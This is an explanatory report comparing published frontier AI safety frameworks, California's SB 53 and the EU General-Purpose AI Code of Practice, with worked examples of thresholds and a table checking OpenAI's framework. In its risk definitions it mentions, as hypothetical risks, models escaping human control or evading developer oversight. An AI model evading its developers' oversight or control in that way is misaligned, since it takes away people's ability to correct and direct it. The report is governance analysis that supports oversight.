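# Published frontier safety frameworks in California, the European Union and Chinese industry

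## What is a frontier safety framework, and where did it come from?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it watches for in its most capable models, how it tests for them, and what it will do when a model becomes too dangerous. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had one, and the number had more than doubled within the year, according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 intergovernmental summit. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. These all began as voluntary documents. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one, signatories of the EU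 Code of Practice commit to write one for the regulator, and Chinese companies have issued similar pledges and frameworks.

### Models, compute and weights

A language model is a network of simple calculating units that stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths are called weights. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. This pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training then adapts the model to particular uses. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

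A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given moment. The companies that signed a pledge at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, archived by AGORA). Scholars often include danger in the definition. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Under the Seoul definition some model is always at the frontier, even if it is harmless, while the Oxford definition can include a model that is a year behind the leaders.

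A lawmaker can't tell in advance from either definition whom a rule will cover, so both California and the EU also count training compute, the total arithmetic used to make a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A common rule of thumb puts the total for a language model at 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. For each weight and token, two of the six operations help compute the model's prediction, and four help work out how to correct the weights. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

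Training compute is a crude measure of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), written by Chinese and international contributors, avoids the problem by defining frontier AI by its capabilities, with no fixed compute threshold.

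Open weights matter for the comparison with China because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the most important publishers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can instead keep a model's weights on its own servers and let users reach the model through a website or a programming interface. Users can run an open-weight model on their own machines, keep sensitive data there and adapt the model, for instance to a language that large companies neglect. They can also retrain it until its safety training is gone, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor push a repair to them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Filters, monitoring and account bans all depend on the developer's control of the servers, so the developer can't enforce them on downloaded copies.

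### The parts of a framework

METR, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, compared twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The frameworks differ in vocabulary and strictness, but a reader who knows one can follow the others.

A typical framework begins with a list of risks. Nearly all developers include help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and most add risks from autonomy, such as a model that can automate AI research or escape human control. The list is deliberately short. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reserves frameworks for harms that are severe, credible, fast or irreversible, and more likely with the model than with existing tools such as search engines. The Forum is an industry body whose members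 include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some developers depart from its criteria, such as Cohere, a Canadian company that covers child sexual exploitation and insecure code.

Developers then test the model's capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, describes the ideal test in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Determined people without expertise would get basic equipment and the model, try to build a weapon, and be compared with a control group that lacked the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers approximate it. They may set volunteers a harmless laboratory task that resembles a hard step in weapons work or, far more cheaply, give the model exam questions. The exam is easier than the real task, so a model that fails it is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous.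 Testers must also try hard to get the model's best performance, since a badly prompted model can look weaker than it is. Only seven of METR's twelve frameworks commit to doing so.

Developers compare test results with risk thresholds, the stated levels at which they must act. The Frontier Model Forum defines a capability threshold as the point at which a model could enable extreme harm if released without safeguards. It distinguishes this from a later judgment about residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Anthropic, for example, set one capability threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Most such thresholds are described in words, but xAI and Magic, a Californian coding company, rely on benchmark scores instead.

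Once a model passes the threshold, the developer must apply two kinds of protection. Safeguards on use include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and vetting customers. Weight security keeps thieves from copying the model, because they could then remove those safeguards. The rest of the framework covers who in the company decides whether a model may go ahead and how often the company reviews the framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of how each harm might occur. Anthropic's original policy required the board to approve changes to it.

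METR counted how many companies cover each of these elements. All twelve describe safeguards on use, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven describe weight security. Commitments that could force a company to give up a product are less common. Nine companies set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. METR checked only whether a passage on each subject exists, which is an easy test to meet.

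Karnofsky's name for the mechanism that joins these parts is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company will wait until they are. An imaginary developer might write:

> Before each release, eighty biology graduates will attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a step in weapons work, half of them with the model's help. If the helped group succeeds at least twice as often as the unhelped group, we will delay the release until an outside team has tried for four weeks to get such help past our filters and failed. We will keep the weights on machines from which no single employee can copy them. If we cannot protect the weights this way, we will stop training stronger models. The chief safety officer makes these decisions and informs the board. We will review this commitment every year.

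Suppose 12 of the 40 unaided graduates succeed, compared with 26 of the 40 who use the model. The ratio is 2.2, which is above the threshold, so the outside team starts trying to get past the filters. It succeeds in the second week. The release is delayed while the engineers fix the flaw, and then the four-week test starts again.

If 23 aided graduates had succeeded, the ratio would have been 1.9 and the company could have released the model the same day with no filters, although a difference of three people in a group of forty could easily be due to chance. Careful developers therefore act before a model reaches the threshold, when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near. Karnofsky calls this gap a buffer. The developer also could not publish these weights, because the filters would not protect downloaded copies. Much depends on details that only insiders see, including which task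 counts as similar, why the threshold ratio is 2 rather than 1.5, and how hard the outside team tried. The officer who decides works for the company, which loses money if it delays the release.

### From company policy to summit pledge

The template for these frameworks dates from 26 September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which it had developed while advising several companies. METR argued that a good policy sets out the capabilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed to contain them, the tests that would give early warning, the company's readiness to pause, and some way for others to verify all this. The appeal was as much political as technical, because people who feared catastrophe and people who thought the fear premature could both accept a policy that called for a halt only if dangerous capabilities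 appeared.

METR expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI" and offered them as a first step that companies could take before regulation. It also accepted that, in some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling despite its commitments if it judged the risks from its rivals unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

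Anthropic published its policy the same month and credited ARC Evals with the idea. It based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that govern American laboratories. A model at AI Safety Level 1 poses no meaningful catastrophic risk. Level 2, where Anthropic placed its own models of the time, covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful to an attacker. Level 3 covers models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic promised not to deploy one if expert attackers could still get meaningful help from it in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic left Level 4 undefined and committed to writing its rules before reaching Level 3. If the models' abilities advanced faster than the protections, Anthropic would have to pause training.

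Governments picked up the idea quickly. A month after a nonprofit proposed it, the UK government made it official guidance in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published on 27 October 2023, days before Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper recommended that companies set thresholds in advance, specify mitigations for each, and be ready to pause. The government also encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit.

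OpenAI followed late in 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It graded models low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, and allowed release only if the grade after safeguards was medium or below. Google DeepMind's framework, which appeared shortly before the Seoul summit, also named capability levels but let the company choose the protections for each level case by case. Karnofsky's comparison in the Carnegie Endowment primer shows that the three earliest frameworks already differed on whether crossing a threshold led to a fixed response.

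Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced on 21 May 2024, at the opening of the Seoul summit. Each pledged to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks, as three companies had already done, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, explain how the company chose them, and give examples. It was also to describe how the company would keep risks below the thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Signatories also promised to assign responsibility and resources inside the company, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing the risks and whether the company follows its framework.

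The wording leaves much to the signatory. According to the copy at AGORA, a company may define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can assess whether it has breached them. It should take input from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. No regulator enforces the text, and breaking it carries no penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. The next day, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds. The law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul Summit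 sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that China was not among them.

Some Chinese companies, however, did sign the corporate pledge. Zhipu, a developer of language models backed by Tencent and others, was the only Chinese company among the original sixteen signatories. The news service MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI had joined by 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, along with Nvidia and Magic. MiniMax makes multimodal models and chatbots that play characters, and 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open models. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign.

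METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) first compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the only companies that had detailed ones at the time. The December 2025 edition covers twelve companies and prints the matching clauses of SB 53 and the EU Code beside excerpts from their policies. All twelve had signed the Seoul pledge, which had twenty signatories by then. The other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, had no framework on METR's list ten months after the pledge's deadline.

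### Four tests of convergence

Covering the same topics is weak evidence that the Californian, European and Chinese texts agree. They converge in substance if they also set similar limits, are similarly binding, allow similar scrutiny and affect decisions in similar ways.

Two developers can both promise to act on biological risk while one has in mind a novice with a kitchen laboratory and the other a state weapons programme. Comparing their frameworks therefore means comparing the actual thresholds and what happens when a model crosses them. Quantitative thresholds would make this easier, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from an American advocacy group, found that even the fuller frameworks companies issued as legal deadlines approached sometimes lack them.

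A statute with fines, a code that companies sign by choice and an industry pledge may use identical words and still carry very different consequences for a company that breaks them. How binding each one is depends on who can enforce it and whether the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

Anyone can assess the text of a published framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), for example, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria each. But checking whether a company ran its tests properly and followed its own rules requires access to its models, results and records. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of compliance and no standardised audits.

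Whether frameworks change companies' decisions is the hardest question to answer, because a company that adds safeguards under its framework might have added them anyway to protect its customers or reputation. The strongest evidence would be a company delaying, narrowing or abandoning a release against its commercial interest because a model crossed a threshold.

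## What must a developer publish under California's SB 53?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it from 1 January 2026. However, the law lets each company decide nearly all of the framework's content.

### Which companies the law covers

A company must publish a framework only if it meets two conditions, set out in the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It must be a "frontier developer", meaning that it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must also be "large", meaning that it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A developer that meets only the compute condition has lighter duties, such as a short report with each model and incident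 reports to the state.

By the 6 × N × D rule of thumb, a model with 500 billion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 33 trillion tokens. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The definitions don't require the developer to be based in California, or even in the United States.

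The law doesn't name the companies it covers, and developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to guess which models meet the compute threshold. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that only a few models, from OpenAI and xAI, had passed it, and that other laboratories would soon follow. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimated that the law would cover five to eight companies but said that no existing model met the threshold.

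The disagreement matters less in 2026. METR's July 2026 guide to the law lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies it governs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, put five laboratories at the frontier of compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the former xAI. The law counts the compute used on one model rather than a laboratory's total, but these five are the most likely to have to publish a framework. They all meet the revenue condition, since the law includes the revenue of affiliates such as SpaceX. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have also published frameworks, are richer than most of the five, so whether the law requires them to publish depends on whether they have trained a single model above the compute threshold.

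California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check this.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder,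 assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

If a model guides a small group through making a nerve agent that kills 60 people, that falls within the definition, unless the model only repeated information that was publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage, the attack probably falls outside the definition because people oversaw the model's conduct, even though the damage is large enough. The definition also excludes sixty deaths in sixty separate incidents, falls in share prices, and risks from the lawful activity of the federal government.

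### Ten topics and no minimum standard

The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, which are listed in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. An earlier, stricter version of the bill would have required the company to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final text sets no minimum safety standard for any of the ten topics, but the company must address each one and then do what it has written.

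Three of the topics make up the if-then core of a framework. The company must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it chooses the thresholds and decides whether to have several tiers. It must describe how it applies mitigations based on the results of those assessments, though the law does not specify any mitigations or an acceptable level of residual risk. It must also describe how it reviews the results and the mitigations when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, but the section does not require it to stop a release because of a bad result.

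The company must explain how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but the law doesn't specify a standard or require the company to adopt one. The company also need only describe its approach to using outside assessors. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, treats their use as optional under the final text and says the company must disclose only whether it used any.

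The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by outsiders and its own staff. The law sets no level of protection, so a company may aim to stop anyone from a lone hacker to a foreign intelligence service. The framework must also describe the internal governance that makes sure the company carries out its own processes, but the law doesn't require a safety officer or a board committee. The company sets its own criteria for updating the framework and for deciding when a modified model is different enough to need a new public report, and the framework must state both.

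The framework must also describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A neighbouring section of the law requires the company to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

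The last topic is catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The law doesn't limit such use, but it requires the company to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Legislators at first planned to make these assessments public, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, which called the whole bill "very light-touch". The final law keeps the summaries confidential.

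*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this design by arguing that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that the evidence about AI risk is still thin. The state therefore lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and keeps the means to check their claims. The weakness is that companies bound by their own commitments have a reason to keep them vague, since a promise to take "appropriate" measures is much harder to break than a promise to run a particular test before each release. Singer and colleagues list the right level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

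### Publishing, revising and redacting

The company must post its framework clearly and conspicuously on its website, review it at least once a year, and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", and no official has to accept the justification. The 30 days start when the company makes the change, so it can work under a weaker rule for up to 30 days before the public learns of it.

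Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, argued that the law stops companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly". A company can still drop a commitment, but it must do so publicly and explain why, which no voluntary framework could guarantee.

Companies may redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state. A reader may therefore learn that a company removed a test threshold but not whether the threshold was strict.

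### The report on each model

The framework describes a company's general method, so SB 53 also requires a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by the day of its release. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report basic facts such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also give people a way to contact it.

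Large developers must add summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also summarise whatever else they did to follow the framework for that model. This can all go into the model card that many companies already publish. Readers can then compare what a company promised with what it did. If a company promises in its framework to run a trial with biology graduates before each release, the report should summarise how the trial went. But the summary may be short, and the law doesn't require the company to publish the underlying data.

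Publishing a model's weights counts as release, because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for copying or modification. Giving a model to outside testers mainly for evaluation does not count, nor does using it only inside the company. A company may therefore use its most capable model internally for months without any public report, although the confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services should cover the model's risks.

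### One framework checked against the list

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major company to set out how it would comply, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It wrote a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI likewise kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May, is both its SB 53 framework and its public summary for the EU Code. Separate documents let a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the one it is legally required to follow.

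The table checks the OpenAI document against the ten topics.

| Topic in SB 53 | What OpenAI's framework contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and on risk guidance from NIST, the US standards agency | Covered, with no promise to meet either |
| Thresholds | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control | Covered in words, with no numbers |
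| Mitigations | "Appropriate" safeguards, and no release while residual risk is above acceptable levels | Covered in general terms |
| Review before release or internal use | Tests before release, an overall judgment and a written justification | Covered for release, thin for internal use |
| Third parties | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Covered, with no commitment |
| Updates | Yearly assessment and a public list of changes, but no test for when a modified model needs a new report in California | Partly covered |
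| Security of unreleased weights | Encryption, approval by several people, access logs, staff screening and trial break-ins | Covered in the most detail |
| Incidents | Detection, investigation and reporting under a separate response plan | Covered |
| Internal governance | Names the responsible company and describes compliance reviews, with more in the Preparedness Framework | Covered briefly |
| Internal use | Applies "in some cases" where a model might get around oversight | Partly covered |

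The thresholds are less precise than they look. A model reaches the second tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, but the document doesn't link any tier to a particular safeguard or specify the tier at which risk becomes unacceptable. OpenAI promises to withhold a model whose residual risk is too high, but it judges case by case what counts as too high. OpenAI says that, as a precaution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

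The weapons tiers also mention only biological and chemical threats, although SB 53 covers radiological and nuclear weapons too. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings, and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. This explanation is reasonable and may satisfy the statute, since OpenAI has described its approach.

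The two partial results are harder to excuse. SB 53 expressly requires a company to explain how it decides that a modified model is different enough to need a new transparency report. OpenAI gives conditions for updating a model's report, such as a material change in its capabilities through further training, but only for models subject to the EU AI Act. The law also requires companies to address all catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI's document covers only evasion of oversight, and only "in some cases". It leaves out other risks from internal use, such as an employee using an unreleased model to design a pathogen.

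OpenAI's framework thus addresses every topic but covers two only in part. The statute doesn't specify how detailed a description must be, and only the state's Attorney General can sue over one with too little detail.

### Copies in other states and a proposal for more

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a safety framework, starting on 1 January 2027, and according to METR it requires more detail than SB 53. Illinois's SB 315 requires a framework from 1 January 2028 and adds a yearly independent audit.

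Opinions differ on whether disclosure is enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for prescriptive rules to keep up. The Governor of California now wants to go further, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Recommendations published on 18 November 2026 would have the state set baseline standards for all AI developers, instead of leaving this to the companies, and would require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment.

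## What must a developer write under the EU Code of Practice, and who reads it?

A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice must write a more detailed framework than California requires. It sends the full text to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. Signing is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not, and the Code gives them a way to comply with it.

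### A binding duty and a voluntary way to meet it

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the machines that hold them. The article doesn't specify which tests are enough or how much risk is too much, and it doesn't mention a framework. The Code's Safety and Security chapter fills these gaps. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

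Systemic risk is broader than California's catastrophic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The impact may come from a model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

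The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no revenue condition. The model with 200 billion weights in the earlier example took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it is just above the European threshold and far below the Californian one. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement printed with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or consider measures other than compute.

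The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, but following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act.

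A company that doesn't sign the Code must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and must report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission expects the company to explain how those measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. The company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about its methods. The Code is therefore a benchmark even for companies that reject it, although they may argue that a different method works as well. A signatory may withdraw at any time, and would then face the same demands.

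### Writing the framework

Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires the framework to describe at a high level how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. The company must also name and justify the trigger points at which it will run quick tests, many of them automated, while it develops and sells a model. A trigger might be reaching a certain amount of training compute or opening the model to a new group of users. The framework must also set out the company's risk thresholds, its criteria for accepting a risk, and the safeguards it would need at each threshold.

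Two of the Code's requirements have no counterpart among SB 53's ten topics. The company must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest threshold its models have reached so far, and explain its assumptions. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must also describe whether and how governments and other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model.

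SB 53 calls for a description of internal governance, while the Code also suggests how to divide responsibility for risk. A board committee oversees how the company handles risk. The executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates, and another executive with no responsibility for those businesses monitors them. Internal auditors then report to the board on whether the arrangement is adequate. The Code presumes that a company meets this requirement if it divides the work this way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a detailed checklist for these roles, based on practice in other safety-critical industries.

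The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a covered model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text. Suppose a company notifies the Commission on 1 June and plans a release on 1 July. Four weeks after the notice is 29 June, but two weeks before the release is 17 June, so the company must approve the framework by 17 June. The AI Office would then have it by 24 June, a week before the release. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval or comments before releasing the model.

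### Following the framework and updating it

Measure 1.2 commits the company to follow what it has written. The company runs the quick tests at the trigger points, monitors the model after release, and looks more closely if the results are worrying. Before release it also carries out a full assessment in four steps. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must repeat the full assessment if something undermines its earlier conclusion, such as a serious incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models.

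Under Measure 1.3, the company must review its framework every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or staff are not following it. The review must consider the models the company expects to develop, sell or use over the next 12 months. It must also record each time the company broke its own framework and why, with a plan to correct the problem if it could happen again. SB 53's ten topics don't include a record of breaches. The Code doesn't require the company to send the review to the AI Office, but the office can ask for records of key decisions.

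Each new version of the framework comes with a log of what changed and why. A company can therefore weaken a commitment if it gives reasons, as it can in California. But the Code requires the framework to remain at least "state-of-the-art", which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. This makes it hard for one company to let its framework fall behind those of its rivals. It offers less protection if all the companies relax their frameworks together, because the standard depends on what the leading companies do.

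### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The company compiles its own list of risks from broad headings such as public health and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include damage to mental health, discrimination, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Regardless of what it lists, the company must also assess the four systemic risks specified in Appendix 1.4.

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks** include both attacks and accidents, for example if a model makes such weapons much easier to acquire.
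- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automatically finding flaws in software.
- **Harmful manipulation** means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation. It probably also leaves out cyberattacks that people direct step by step, which the Code covers. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy names almost the same four risks as the Code, according to *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai Global, 2026).

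### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four specified risks, Commitment 4 requires the company to define "systemic risk tiers", the Code's name for risk thresholds. The tiers must describe capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. The company must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

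According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the Code forces companies to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around release. That is a gain, but each company still chooses its own limit. The Code doesn't say how likely a catastrophe must be before the risk becomes unacceptable, and it lets companies give their estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". Two signatories can therefore follow the same procedure and accept very different risks.

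The company must also keep a safety margin between its estimate of the risk and its limit. The margin must allow for capabilities that improve after the tests, tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers may get around. The imaginary developer whose trial with biology graduates had a threshold ratio of 2 would have to allow for chance in so small a trial, perhaps by acting at 1.5. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no number.

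The Code is more concrete about weight security. The company must say which attackers it aims to stop, and these must include insiders and criminal groups that have roughly the skill of ten experienced professionals, several months to work and up to €1 million to spend. SB 53 sets no such minimum. The Code exempts a model if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

Measure 4.2 allows a company to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. SB 53 has no such rule. Recall is of little use for open weights, so a developer that publishes them has to judge the risks correctly before release. The Code requires safeguards that can resist attacks such as retraining, taking into account how the company plans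 to distribute the model.

Outsiders can check little of this, as OpenAI's case shows. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported in July that the company had explained how its work fits the Code. Its public summary for the Code is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which contains the same loosely worded thresholds that OpenAI offers California. The public can't tell whether the full text, which the AI Office can read, is more exact.

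### Tests by outsiders, and the models that escape them

The Code requires the company's testers to try at least as hard as a likely attacker to get the model's best performance. It suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most evaluations. They should have suitable access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

The company must also have qualified independent evaluators, who do not depend on it financially and are not under its control, test the model for each systemic risk. Outside testing is optional in California, which is one of the largest differences between the two texts. Under one of two exceptions, a company may go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when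 it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to believe its risks are unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different way for harm to occur, scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known features that would materially increase the risk. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

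Suppose a company releases a large model after a full assessment and two months later sells a smaller, cheaper version with lower scores. The company would probably learn little from repeating the outside tests, and the exemption saves time and money. The exemption is harder to defend when the reference model dates from before July 2025, because that model may never have gone through the Code's full assessment. The most capable models of 2026 would rarely qualify through comparison with these older models, because they score much higher. However, the company makes the comparison itself and must justify it only in its report to the AI Office.

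After release, the company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exemption applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the Code's rules. It also may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as a finding that would itself materially increase the risk.

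### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The framework covers the company's general method, and the model report applies it to one model. The report must explain why the company judged the risks acceptable, how large a safety margin it used and what would undermine that judgment. It must include all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can read some of the model's actual answers, and it can ask for more. SB 53 requires only summaries. The EU model report also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

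| Document | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and updates | The full text, within five business days of the company's approval | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | The full text by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office trusts the company's good faith and has an interim report | A summary, on the same condition |
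| Details of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards | On request | Nothing required |
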